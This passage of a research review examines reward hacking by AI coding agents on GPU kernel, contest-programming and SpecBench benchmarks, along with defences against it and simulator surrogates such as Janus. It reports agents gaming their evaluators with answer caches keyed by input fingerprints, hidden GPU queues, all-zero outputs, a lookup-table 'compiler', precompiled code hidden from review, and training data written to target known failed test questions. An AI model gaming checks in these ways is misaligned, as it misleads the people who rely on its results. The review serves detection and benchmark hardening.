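| Returning a saved answer | 67 (1.6%) | Copy the inputs to new addresses for each run; have a language model read the code |
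| Other | 29 (0.7%) | Count background threads; repeat the correctness check on new inputs |

Whether the largest category counts as an exploit depends on how much accuracy is lost. A kernel that calculates with 16-bit numbers and converts the result to 32 bits really does run faster, but its result is less accurate. SOL-ExecBench permits this on some tasks if the result stays within a tight tolerance, and the winning TriMul kernel did something similar within its competition's rules. Without this category, the exploit rate is about 8%, which is still far above the one in 1,000 supposed in the previous section and includes only the exploits that the checks caught.

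Programs can exploit the synchronisation problem described earlier by running the kernel in a different GPU queue from the one being timed. They can also hide work in background threads. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a model trained by reinforcement learning discovered the extra-queue trick and recorded an 18-fold speed-up "that was entirely artificial".

A subtler version involved Nvidia's software for recording a series of GPU operations and replaying them later with little overhead. One kernel sent its calculation to a queue that wasn't being recorded. During the recording pass, the GPU did the calculation and left the correct answer in the output memory, but the recording was empty. Each timed replay then did nothing and finished almost instantly, with the correct answer already in place. The cause was a missing setting that a programmer could easily forget.

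Because of this defence, SOL-ExecBench now also forbids legitimate programs that use several queues to do independent work at once. Lin and colleagues accept this because large kernels for language models usually gain little from extra queues.

The evaluator runs each kernel 50 times per trial to reduce timing noise. A kernel can exploit this repetition by calculating the answer once during the correctness check, storing it, and returning it during the timed runs. Some kernels did this by storing the input's memory address, so SOL-ExecBench copies the inputs and shifts their addresses by 256 bytes on every run.

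A copy contains the same numbers, though, and a program can recognise those instead. In *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, Twinkle, an AI agent working for a programmer, describes doing this on a GPUMODE leaderboard. The task was to find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of large batches of matrices. Twinkle's entry took first place at 1,203 microseconds, against 7,100 for second place. The best solver it had built without the trick took 29,932 microseconds.

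The program sampled 256 numbers from each batch and used them as a fingerprint. During the untimed warm-up, it solved the problem properly and saved the answer under that fingerprint. During the timed run, it looked the answer up and spent most of the 1,203 microseconds taking the fingerprint. The evaluator cleared the GPU's cache between runs but not the program's own store of answers, and it passed every answer because they were all correct.

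The entry is no longer on the leaderboard. Twinkle's remedy is to give the kernel new numbers on every timed run and never reuse them, so saving answers is pointless however the kernel stores them. SOL-ExecBench instead relies on a language model to spot code that saves answers. This protection is weaker, since agents in the same study sometimes hid precompiled machine code in their submissions to avoid review.

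Kernels can also postpone the computation until after timing. The kernel returns a placeholder instead of an array of numbers, and the placeholder performs the calculation only when another program compares it with the correct answer. The output passes that comparison, but the measured time leaves out the calculation. SOL-ExecBench blocks this by accepting only ordinary arrays whose numbers are already filled in.

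These problems aren't limited to Nvidia's hardware. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, lists risks that include saved answers, work hidden outside the timed window and altered timing functions. It also guards against submissions that pass the job to an existing library, and gives credit for speed only when it detects the submitted kernel running on the chip.

### Faster than the hardware allows

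Each of these defences targets a known trick. A physical speed limit can expose a false result even when nobody knows how the kernel produced it. A GPU can do only so many calculations a second and move only so many bytes, so every task has a minimum time:

T_min = max(calculations ÷ peak calculation rate, bytes moved ÷ peak memory bandwidth).

Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates the minimum time an H100 needs to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers. The multiplication takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, calculations, which need at least 0.138 milliseconds at the chip's peak of 990 trillion a second. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 100 million bytes, which takes 0.03 milliseconds. The calculations and data transfer can overlap, so the minimum is the larger figure, 0.138 milliseconds, and a measured time of 0.05 milliseconds must be wrong.

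SOL-ExecBench computes such a limit for each task and builds its score around it. If T_k is the kernel's time and T_b the time of a baseline, the score is

S = (T_b − T_min) / ((T_k − T_min) + (T_b − T_min)).

Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that takes 75 microseconds scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. A kernel falsely timed at 5 microseconds would score 10, though the maximum is supposed to be 1. Lin and colleagues therefore treat any time below the limit as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the limit.

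The limit itself may be wrong, because the software that derives it uses the sizes of the arrays and ignores the numbers in them. For example, if it counted every multiplication by zero, the legitimate shortcut of skipping them for diagonal matrices would look physically impossible.

A modest cheat also escapes detection. When Lin and colleagues used the PyTorch versions as the baseline, the agents' kernels had a median score of 0.732, which corresponds to about 68 microseconds in the example above. A trick that cut the reported time from 68 to 55 microseconds would look like excellent engineering.

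### When a kernel can return zeros

The correctness check can be at fault as well as the timer. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that KernelBench accepts an array of zeros on some of its problems. The benchmark compares each number y′ in the kernel's output with the correct number y, and accepts it if

|y′ − y| ≤ t + t × |y′|.

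The tolerance t is 10⁻⁴ for 32-bit numbers and 10⁻² for 16-bit ones. If the kernel returns y′ = 0, the check becomes |y| ≤ t. A 32-bit kernel that returns only zeros therefore passes whenever every correct output is from −0.0001 to 0.0001.

One KernelBench problem applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers. Each output row must sum to 1, so the average output is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. That is 40 times smaller than the stricter tolerance and 4,000 times smaller than the looser one. Of the 60 problems that Agarwal and colleagues examined, an output of all zeros passes on two at the stricter tolerance and on four at the looser one.

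Two of their own kernels had benefited from the looser tolerance. The first, with a speed-up of 1.741, applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of to whole rows. Each block summed to 1, so each row summed to 384 instead of 1. The outputs were hundreds of times too large, but they were still only about 0.001, so the error was within the tolerance of 10⁻². The kernel would have failed at 10⁻⁴, though an array of zeros would still pass. The second kernel filled in 0.3% of its output and scored a speed-up of 283.

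They investigated the second kernel because memory cannot move data fast enough for a 283-fold gain. The first did not look suspicious, and for two days they considered it their best result. A language model wrote both kernels, and neither came from a search or from training that rewarded high scores. A search loop scored by this evaluator would have ranked the 283-fold kernel above every legitimate one.

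Agarwal and colleagues propose checking every claimed speed-up in a separate process with tests that don't depend on the size of the numbers:

- The total error, taken as the square root of the summed squares, must be below 2% of the correct output's size measured the same way. The largest single error must also be below 5% of the largest correct number. An array of zeros has an error of 100% on both.
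- The kernel must fill in about as much of its output as the reference does.
- Where the mathematics guarantees some property, the output must have it. Softmax rows, for example, must sum to 1.

They also time the kernel again with the benchmark's own method. They say that any one of the three checks on the output would catch both faulty kernels, but the second check seems unlikely to catch the first kernel, which had filled in every block. If a few numbers in the output are much larger than the rest, a kernel could also return zeros for the small ones and stay within both error limits, so using the checks together is safer.

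The flaw is easy to recreate. When Agarwal and colleagues built 12 new problems for recommendation systems, the largest correct output in one was 0.0125, barely above the looser tolerance. They noticed and rescaled the data.

Their evaluator also underrated some good kernels. At one point it gave the reference and the new kernel different random weights, so three correct kernels appeared wrong by 140%. They list ten measurement errors over 19 experiments, two of which hid real improvements. Running a known-good kernel through the whole process exposed four of the ten.

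### From a faster kernel to a faster program

A kernel can pass every one of these checks and still make little difference to the people who use it. If an operation takes up a share s of a program's running time and a new kernel makes it σ times as fast, the program's running time falls by

s × (1 − 1/σ).

The GPT-5.6 kernels that passed full verification had a median speed-up of 1.235. That speed-up saves 0.6% of the total running time when the operation takes up 3% of it, and 7.6% when the operation takes up 40%.

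Agarwal and colleagues measured s in seven real workloads on A100 processors. They counted the operations that generated kernels might plausibly improve, and excluded those for which highly tuned libraries already exist:

| Workload | Share of running time open to improvement |
|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter language model, answering | 8.9% |
| 14-billion-parameter language model, training | 16.1% |
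| 14-billion-parameter language model, answering | 16.8% |
| Recommendation system, training | 41.9% |
| Image classifier, classifying | 46.1% |
| Image classifier, training | 55.3% |
| Recommendation system, recommending | 58.2% |

Language models spend most of their time on large matrix multiplications that Nvidia's libraries already handle well, and the larger of the two models has even less room for improvement. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the realistic gain for such models is roughly 1%.

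Recommendation systems offer a larger potential saving. On the 12 new problems, GPT-5.6 wrote a faster kernel for five, with a median speed-up of 1.552. Applying that success rate and speed-up to the 58.2% share gives a saving of 8.63%. This is a projection, since the kernels were not timed in a working recommendation system. It also covers only one model of each kind, on one type of GPU, at one input size. But it suggests why a search scored on isolated kernels can produce large, real gains that users of the finished program would hardly notice.

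## How large is the gap, and is it larger where scores are measured?

In the most direct comparison so far, 74% of searches for faster GPU kernels raised the surrogate score without raising the golden one, compared with 47% of searches for better contest programs. This result fits the expectation that gaps are wider where scores come from measurement. But the two tasks differ in other ways that could explain it, and a related study found even wider gaps on tests with almost no random error.

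### Kernels and contest programs

The comparison appears in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), a study by Weco AI, a company that builds search agents for code. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, reprint it in full alongside their later work on larger programs. They ran the same tree-search agent on 43 kernel tasks from KernelBench and 10 problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of past programming contests. The agent saw only a public score, and a private score served as the golden metric:

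- For a kernel, the public score was its speed-up when it ran alone. The private score was the training speed of a whole AI model that used the kernel.
- For a contest program, the public score came from a limited set of test cases and the private score from the full hidden set.

They labelled a run as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private score did not. A kernel that failed during training also counted.

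The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in November 2025. The team ran each search three times, for 100 steps each time. The headline figures, 73.8% and 46.8%, combine five versions of the agent, four of which reviewed their own work. The table covers only the plain version, which did not.

| Model | Kernels: runs labelled reward hacking | Kernels: mean gap | ALE-Bench: runs labelled reward hacking | ALE-Bench: mean gap |
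|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 43.3% | 2.24 ± 2.10 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 0.96 ± 0.24 | 55.7% | 1.84 ± 1.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 33.3% | 0.83 ± 0.08 |

The gap here is the public improvement minus the private improvement, each relative to starting performance. A kernel that runs 1.8 times as fast when timed alone but leaves training speed unchanged has a gap of 0.8.

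For all three models, reward hacking was more common on kernels, but the mean gap was larger on ALE-Bench. Two of the ALE-Bench means are very uncertain, and the two scales are hardly comparable. The score of a contest program that starts out weak can rise several-fold, so a gap of 2 there may be no more serious than a gap of 0.5 on a kernel. The share of runs with reward hacking is a better basis for comparison, though it also has problems.

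On kernels, the share of runs with a public gain exceeded the share with a private gain by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and 57.8 at step 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that early steps find most of the legitimate gains and later ones increasingly exploit the score. But the difference could grow just as much at a constant rate of exploitation, because more runs find a faster kernel as the search continues. For example, if a quarter of the kernels that run faster on their own also sped up training at every stage, and the share of runs that had found a faster kernel rose from 35% at step 10 to 77% at step 100, the difference would grow from 26 points to 58.

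### Honest speed-ups that look like reward hacking

Even a large kernel speed-up may barely change the running time of a whole model. A kernel that makes an operation 1.5 times as fast saves only 1.7% of training time if that operation takes up 5% of it. The table shows how this kernel, whose speed-up is real, would fare under the study's definitions as the operation's share of training time varies. The table uses an illustrative random error of 2 percentage points for comparisons of training speed.

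| Share of training time | True gain in training speed | Gap | Chance of a reward-hacking label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.50 | 43% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 0.48 | 20% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 0.47 | 4% |
| 20% | 7.1% | 0.43 | under 0.1% |

The gap is close to 0.5 in every row, although the kernel really is 1.5 times as fast. A kernel that doubled the speed of an operation with a 5% share would have a gap of 0.97. Mean gaps of 0.7 to 1.0 could therefore arise without exploitation. A fairer gap would compare the measured gain in training speed with the gain expected from the isolated speed-up, which is 1.7% in the second row.

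Noise can't explain the whole result, though. If a kernel leaves training speed unchanged or improves it, symmetric noise will push the measured result to 1.0 or below at most half the time. The plain agent's average rate on kernels was 78.5%. For the rate to be that high, at least 57% of runs must have produced a kernel that slowed training down or failed during it, unless the training measurement was biased.

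Some of these failures probably came from conditions that the public score didn't cover. Zhao and colleagues mention kernels that disable gradients, which a model needs to learn. Such a kernel can be fast when run alone but useless for training. The study doesn't report how many kernels failed outright, how many slowed training and how many made too little difference to detect.

### ALE-Bench scores are measured too

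*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) takes its problems from contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder. In one, a program receives a large set of deliveries on a grid and must choose a required number of them, then plan a route that makes each pickup before its drop-off. Shorter routes score better, but finding the shortest one would take far too long.

An evaluator can check any one route exactly. But people want a program that plans good routes for any set of deliveries, and a search can overfit the finite set of cases used to compute the public score.

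The processor can also affect scores. Programs have 2 to 10 seconds to run per case, and many use simulated annealing, a method that keeps trying small changes to a solution. A faster processor can try more changes in that time and may find a better route. Imajuku and colleagues acknowledge that results can depend on hardware, and they provide scripts that set up a standard machine.

The Weco study compared two kinds of measured score, neither of which came from an exact checker. Its golden metrics also differ in how closely they resemble the surrogates. Hidden contest cases test the same problem as the public ones, but training a whole model is very different from running one kernel. That difference alone could make reward hacking look more common on kernels.

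The 47% rate on ALE-Bench is surprising given the benchmark's original results. When Imajuku and colleagues let models refine their programs for four hours using public scores, average performance on the hidden cases rose by more than 400 points, on a scale that typically runs from 0 to 3,500. The average can rise this much even if many runs gain nothing, but the increase suggests that the public cases are usually a useful guide to the hidden ones.

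Results from a newer model are consistent with this, though they cover only one problem. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) reports leaderboard scores for Claude Opus 5 on an ALE-Bench task about enclosing mackerel while leaving out sardines. The score rose only 1.2%, from 543,052 with one round of refinement to 549,790 with sixteen, but there is no sign that the extra rounds did harm.

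A cleaner test of whether measurement widens the gap would keep the task and golden metric fixed and change only the evaluator. Arunkumar and colleagues did this for model training in their experiment on access rules, and found that both random and systematic errors could do serious damage. The Weco comparison is consistent with a wider gap for measured scores, but it can't show that measurement is the cause.

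### Asking the agent to review its own search

The four other versions of the Weco agent used "retrospection", in which the model reviewed the code changes and scores so far at certain points and assessed whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If it flagged possible exploitation, later prompts included the warning. Nothing else changed, so the search still chose candidates by their public scores.

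The team varied when these reviews took place. Three versions had a fixed probability of holding a review after each step, and one held a review whenever the search reached a new best score.

| When the agent reviewed its search | Kernel runs labelled reward hacking | ALE-Bench runs labelled reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
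| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

It is hard to see why about 15 reviews in a 100-step search would help when 10 or 20 don't. If the runs were independent, chance should usually produce differences of only about 3 points with 387 kernel runs per version, much less than the 17-point drop. Runs on the same task may have tended to succeed or fail together, or something else may have differed between the versions.

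Retrospection, which reviews each new best score, makes more sense because a sudden jump is often the first sign of an exploit. It had the lowest exploit rate on kernels but the highest on ALE-Bench, where the rate rose by 21 points. With only ten contest problems, part of that rise could be chance. Even so, retrospection isn't a reliable safeguard, since its effect changed direction between the two benchmarks.

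### Wide gaps without noise

SpecBench, the team's later benchmark, uses tests that mostly return the same result on every run. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must build a complete program from a written specification. The reference programs range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines of code to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000.

The agent can run the visible tests any number of times, and each one checks a single feature. The held-out tests combine features that the specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a held-out test might require all three in one query. The gap is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests.

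Zhao and colleagues collected about 2,000 runs from OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and an open-source agent with several other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Nearly every combination scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's gap between visible and held-out scores was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search methods the team tried.

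The gap tended to grow with program size. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000.

The clearest exploit came from Codex on the C compiler task, which involved translating C programs into processor instructions. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, GCC, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognised each test program and produced the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

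Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests, a gap of only 10 points. The search selected the fake because its visible score was higher.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Much more often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code that grouped rows couldn't find columns from a joined table.

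Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. Suppose each feature of a program works in 90% of the tests that use it, and features fail independently. A test of one feature passes 90% of the time, while a test that needs three features passes 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. The gap is 17 points even if nobody optimized the program against either set of tests. Larger programs have more features that can interact, so a gap that grows with size isn't necessarily evidence of more reward hacking.

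A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, using a large GCC test suite for feedback, passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It handled most valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones, such as a program that passes three values to a function that takes two. The GCC suite had only checked that valid programs ran correctly. Half of SpecBench's held-out compiler tests came from that suite, so the gap on unfamiliar tests is probably wider than 14.5 points.

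Adding tests for feature combinations to the visible set cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed it on several others. Zhao and colleagues think extra tests help when an agent can write the missing code but has had no reason to.

Missing test coverage can therefore open a very wide gap without any random error, so a wide gap on kernels isn't evidence of noise unless someone has ruled out conditions that the tests missed. Because SpecBench has no measured scores for comparison, it doesn't show whether measurement also widens the gap.

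### A fairer test of generated kernels

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta and Stanford, examines two such omissions in KernelBench. The team tested seven models in May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote five kernels per problem without feedback, and the team kept the fastest correct one. With so little selection, most of the gap had to come from the evaluator.

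They first changed the baseline. KernelBench had timed PyTorch with TF32 turned off. TF32 is a mode on recent Nvidia processors that multiplies matrices much faster at slightly lower precision, and PyTorch users can turn it on with one setting. They also checked each kernel on hidden inputs, which they made by multiplying the original inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1.

With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. None of the other models did better. The cause of the drop depended on the type of problem:

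| GPT-5.5's average speed-up | Original scoring | After one change | After both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 1.37 | 1.17 (hidden inputs) | 0.90 |
| Chains of operations | 1.67 | 0.88 (TF32 baseline) | 0.85 |

A slow baseline inflates every kernel's speed-up on a problem by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which kernel a search picks, but a narrow set of test inputs can affect that choice. The original inputs were never negative, and GPT-5.5 exploited this in a kernel for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The kernel returned its input unchanged and scored a speed-up of 374.

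On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model's kernel passed the original check but failed on the hidden inputs. Some of these kernels were legitimate attempts that used numerically unstable formulas. After both changes, 453 kernels still beat PyTorch. Two language models reviewed all 453 and both flagged six as suspicious. A manual check confirmed that four of the six were exploits.

That is less than 1%, compared with the 70–84% of kernel runs that Weco labelled as reward hacking. The two figures are compatible because they count different things. Zhang and colleagues looked for code that exploited the test inputs, and they never put the kernels into a larger program. Weco ran a much longer search and counted any kernel that was faster alone but didn't speed up training.

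The speed-up of 0.88 doesn't apply to generated kernels in general either. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the new baseline penalises kernels that pass matrix multiplications to Nvidia's own library. When they repeated the test with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5's average speed-up on chains of operations was 1.63. The tests covered only one type of processor, and models that revise their kernels after feedback would probably do better.

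### Does reward hacking decline as agents improve?

In September 2026, Weco published evidence that it can. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an agent repeatedly rewrite the code of another research agent. The system kept a rewrite only if the new version did better on hidden evaluations. The evaluations covered machine learning, contest-style algorithms and the design of AI agents, but not GPU kernels. The system accepted seven rewrites over eight days.

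The team then tested three of the successive agents on kernels. All three used Gemini 3 Flash, so any difference came from the code around the model. The agents optimized kernels that ran alone, and the team inserted the optimized kernels into three kinds of model during training, which gave 38 pairs of kernel and training task.

| Agent | Pairs labelled reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original | 55% |
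| After five accepted rewrites | 39% |
| After seven accepted rewrites | 32% |
| Weco's human-engineered agent | 39% |

With 38 pairs, the fall from 55% to 32% is a change from 21 pairs to 12. That is about twice the difference chance would typically produce if the pairs were independent, which they probably aren't. The final agent beat the human-engineered one by only three pairs. The decline is encouraging, but it needs to be confirmed in a larger test.

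These rates aren't comparable with the earlier 73.8%, because the searches lasted 20 steps instead of 100 and reward hacking was defined differently. Here, a kernel counted as reward hacking if its speed-up was more than 1.02 times when run alone and it then either crashed during training or lost more than half of that speed-up there.

"Half of its speed-up" is ambiguous. For a kernel that is 1.5 times as fast alone, it could mean half of the 50% gain, so training would have to become 25% faster. That would require the operation to take up 60% of training time, so most legitimate kernels would fail. It could also mean half of 1.5, in which case the kernel passes unless training slows to 0.75 times its original speed. The team applied the same rule to every agent, so the decline is informative under either reading.

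Nobody knows which rewrites caused it. One added to every code-writing prompt a reminder that a hidden evaluation would judge the result and that the model should prefer robust solutions. Another penalised unusually high scores, but this rule never changed which candidate the agent selected when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it over the test runs.

Reward hacking has not generally declined in newer models. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined five agent benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. Among models released before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, confirmed reward hacking generally became more common in later releases, though not in every one. The study did not equalise access to the internet or to a project's past versions, so some models may have had more opportunities to cheat than others. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026)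 still describes agents reporting false speed-ups of more than 1,000 times on kernels.

The opportunity to hack seems to matter at least as much as the model. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) studied agents that try to raise another model's benchmark score by training it. The study's judge flagged most runs for reward hacking when the target was BFCL, a test of how well models use software tools. No agent hacked when the target was AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

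The method differed between models too. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 accounted for 24 of the 36 cases, and in 22 of those they looked up which test questions the trained model had failed and wrote training examples to cover them. OpenAI's models accounted for only four cases, and in three of those the agent retrained the model with different random seeds and kept the highest score, deliberately selecting for random error.

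## What happens when a simulator or a predictive model replaces the measurement?

Replacing a slow measurement with a simulator or a predictive model lets a search score far more candidates, usually with less random error. It also adds systematic error, which repeat scoring doesn't reveal because the error is the same each time the same candidate is scored. The harm depends mainly on whether the error differs between candidates and on how often the search uses the real measurement.

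People accept the extra error because real measurements can take hours or days. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the time needed to check two of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results with the time needed to test designs in three engineering fields. The last column scales these times up to 25,600 candidates, the size of the TriMul search.

| What the evaluator checks | Time per candidate | 25,600 candidates, one at a time |
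|---|---|---|
| A faster way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices | 0.7 milliseconds | 18 seconds |
| 593 spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | 0.62 seconds | 4.4 hours |
| A cavity that traps light (detailed simulation) | 10 hours | 29 years |
| Congestion control in a data centre (detailed simulation) | 11–27 hours | 32–79 years |
| Fast charging of a physical battery | 4 days | 280 years |

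Two of the slow tests are themselves simulations, so a fast model of either one would be a surrogate for another surrogate.

### When a simulator's error changes the winner

Suppose a simulator predicts a response time of 100 milliseconds for design A and 110 for design B. If it leaves out a 15-millisecond delay that affects both equally, the true times are 115 and 125, and A is still faster. But if the missing delay comes from moving data between machines, and A moves more data, the delay might be 30 milliseconds for A and 5 for B. The true times would then be 130 and 115, and the simulator would rank the designs in the wrong order on every run.

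In the earlier decomposition, this is a b(x) that varies between candidates. A search is especially likely to run into it, because a design scores better when the simulator leaves out more of its drawbacks.

### The optimistic case

*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) argues that the performance of computer systems is unusually easy to verify. Researchers can test a new scheduler by running it on representative workloads and comparing the results with the old scheduler's. Correctness is often easy to check too. A load balancer, for example, only has to assign every task. The code that changes is usually short enough for a person to read. Systems researchers also already use simulators, which can be orders of magnitude faster than the real system.

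Two months later, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu et al., 2025) extended the work to ten problems. Each search ran for 100 iterations, took at most eight hours and cost at most $30. One search found a method for spreading work across GPUs that ran 13 times as fast as the existing one and balanced the load equally well. Another cut the queue in a simulated data-centre network by 49% with similar throughput.

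Some of these gains depend heavily on the simulator. In one problem, the search ordered database transactions to minimize interference between them, and it found schedules about 60% better than a leading method's. The simulator counted every database operation as one unit of time, but in a real database some operations take much longer than others. The schedules may still be good there, but the 60% figure describes their performance in the simulator.

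Both papers describe building faithful, low-compute simulators of operating systems and databases as "far from trivial", and add that the fidelity a simulator needs depends on both the system and the designs the search explores. The second point matters because a simulator that ranks human designs correctly may fail on the unusual designs that a search finds. Cheng and colleagues suggest refining a simulator until its results match the real system's, and testing candidates in stages, from a rough cost model up to the real system. They also say the approach suits problems with fast evaluations, which excludes the slow tests in the table above.

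Their own searches sometimes exploited the evaluator. A program that was supposed to find cheap routes for copying data between cloud providers cut the cost by 90% by not sending some of the data. Some of the simulators also had random error. The network simulator varied the starting times of data flows by up to 10 milliseconds, and one search framework's results differed by 14.71 points between identical runs. They recommend scoring each candidate several times and taking the median.

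### Can language models tell when a simulator's error matters?

One possible safeguard is to have a language model review the simulator's choice. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this in *SIRIS*. They used a simulator of the computer systems that serve language models to users as the reference, then made copies of it, each with one of seven changes to its calculations. One copy gave every pair of GPUs its own network link, although the pairs shared a single link in the specification.

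Each problem gives four designs and asks which will respond fastest under a given workload. The problems come in pairs with the same four designs and the same change to the simulator, but different workloads. The altered simulator ranks the same design first in both problems, while the reference simulator ranks that design first in only one. A model that always picks the altered simulator's top design therefore gets one problem in each pair right and scores 50%.

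There were 29 pairs, and 13 models attempted each problem three times under each condition. The models could read the simulator's code and results, but nobody told them that anything had changed. After choosing a design, they reviewed their choice once.

| Evidence available | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | The other 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 34% | 37% | 20–37% |
| Altered simulator | 95% | 86% | 49–67% |
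| Reference simulator | 100% | 100% | 90–100% |

Most of the models did little better than blindly following the altered simulator. Models identified the simulator's error in 1,238 responses but still chose the wrong design in 319 of them. In 190 of those 319, they kept the altered simulator's wrong choice, and in 102 they abandoned a correct one.

Telling a model to look for errors had mixed effects. When Hwang and colleagues instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to check the simulator's code against the specification, the number of attempts it solved rose from 34 to 59 of the 87 in which the simulator was wrong, but fell from 76 to 60 of the 87 in which the simulator was right. Giving the model more evidence could also make it less accurate. When the simulator was wrong, the same model was right 48% of the time with only the code and settings, but 10% of the time when it also had detailed records of the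 simulated runs.

A search loop that keeps the highest score always follows its simulator. Whether adding a reviewer model would improve its decisions depends on how often the simulator is wrong, which in this test was half the time by design. If the simulator were wrong in 10% of decisions, the loop would be right 90% of the time without a reviewer. With the accuracies measured here, GPT-6 Astra would be right about 93% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol only 81%. GPT-6.1 Sol would help only if the simulator were wrong in more than about 18% of decisions.

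The test may also be easier than reviewing a real search, because the four designs came from published systems or simple settings, and no search had selected them for exploiting the simulator. The reference is also a simulator, so a "correct" choice might not be the fastest on real hardware.

### Janus: updating the surrogate during the search

Liu and colleagues give an example of a search that relies on a fixed surrogate. They trained a model to predict how brightly variants of green fluorescent protein glow, using variants close to the natural one, and then used its predictions to guide a search through more distant variants. The predicted score of the selected variants rose to about 5.6, while their measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

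Their remedy, Janus, improves the surrogate and the candidates together:

1. A language model writes several small programs that predict a candidate's real score. It works from a description of the problem, so it can build in known equations or abrupt changes, such as the point at which a network becomes congested. Janus then fits the programs' adjustable numbers to the real results collected so far.
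2. The language model proposes new candidates, and Janus scores them with the programs that have the best record on similar ones.
3. At regular intervals, Janus sends a candidate for real evaluation. It favours high predicted scores, but also uncertain predictions and candidates unlike those already tested.
4. Once the real result arrives, Janus discards the prediction. A candidate can become a parent or the new best only if it has a valid real result. Janus also raises or lowers the weight of the programs that favoured it.
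5. After each batch of real results, Janus refits the programs and rescores the waiting candidates. The language model periodically writes new programs too, and Janus gives priority to those that best identify the top real results.

Janus also sends some candidates for real evaluation without ranking them first, in case all the programs underrate the same kind of design.

Because of step 4, a bad prediction can waste a real evaluation or delay the evaluation of a good candidate, but it can't inflate the final winner's score. Any remaining gap comes from the real evaluator, including the effect of choosing the best of several noisy results.

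Predictors written by a language model can make better use of scarce data. In one test, Liu and colleagues fitted several kinds of model to 12 network simulations and used them to predict how many computers could send data at once before the network dropped packets. The language model's program was off by an average of 0.5 steps on the scale of sender counts tested, compared with 2.125 for the best conventional model.

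They tried Janus on five design problems, with three runs of each, and compared it with an ordinary search that sent every candidate for real evaluation. The table gives the number of real evaluations each method needed to reach 99% of the ordinary search's final improvement.

| Problem | Ordinary search | Janus | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charging | 82 | 32 | 61% |
| Network queues | 222 | 100 | 55% |
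| Separating two wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 | 17% |
| Chemical reactor control | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| Restocking perishable goods | 29 | 5 | 83% |

The average reduction was 59.1%, and Janus also finished with better designs on all five problems. When it couldn't write new predictors, its final improvement fell from 6.0% to 5.2% on network queues and from 656% to 430% on the light problem. Using only one predictor at a time reduced the improvement on the light problem further, to 341%, although results there varied widely between runs.

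The benefit depends partly on the language model. With the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, Janus did worse than the ordinary search on average during the battery problem, though it still had the better final result. It also used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many tokens per real evaluation, which is worthwhile only when real evaluations are expensive.

The "real" evaluators in all five experiments were simulations. For batteries, the evaluator simulated 30 charging cycles at each of three temperatures and used a formula to predict battery lifetime. The experiments are good evidence that Janus can reduce calls to a slow evaluator. But nobody charged a physical battery with the winning designs, so the gap between predicted and actual lifetime is unknown.

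### Predicting a kernel's speed

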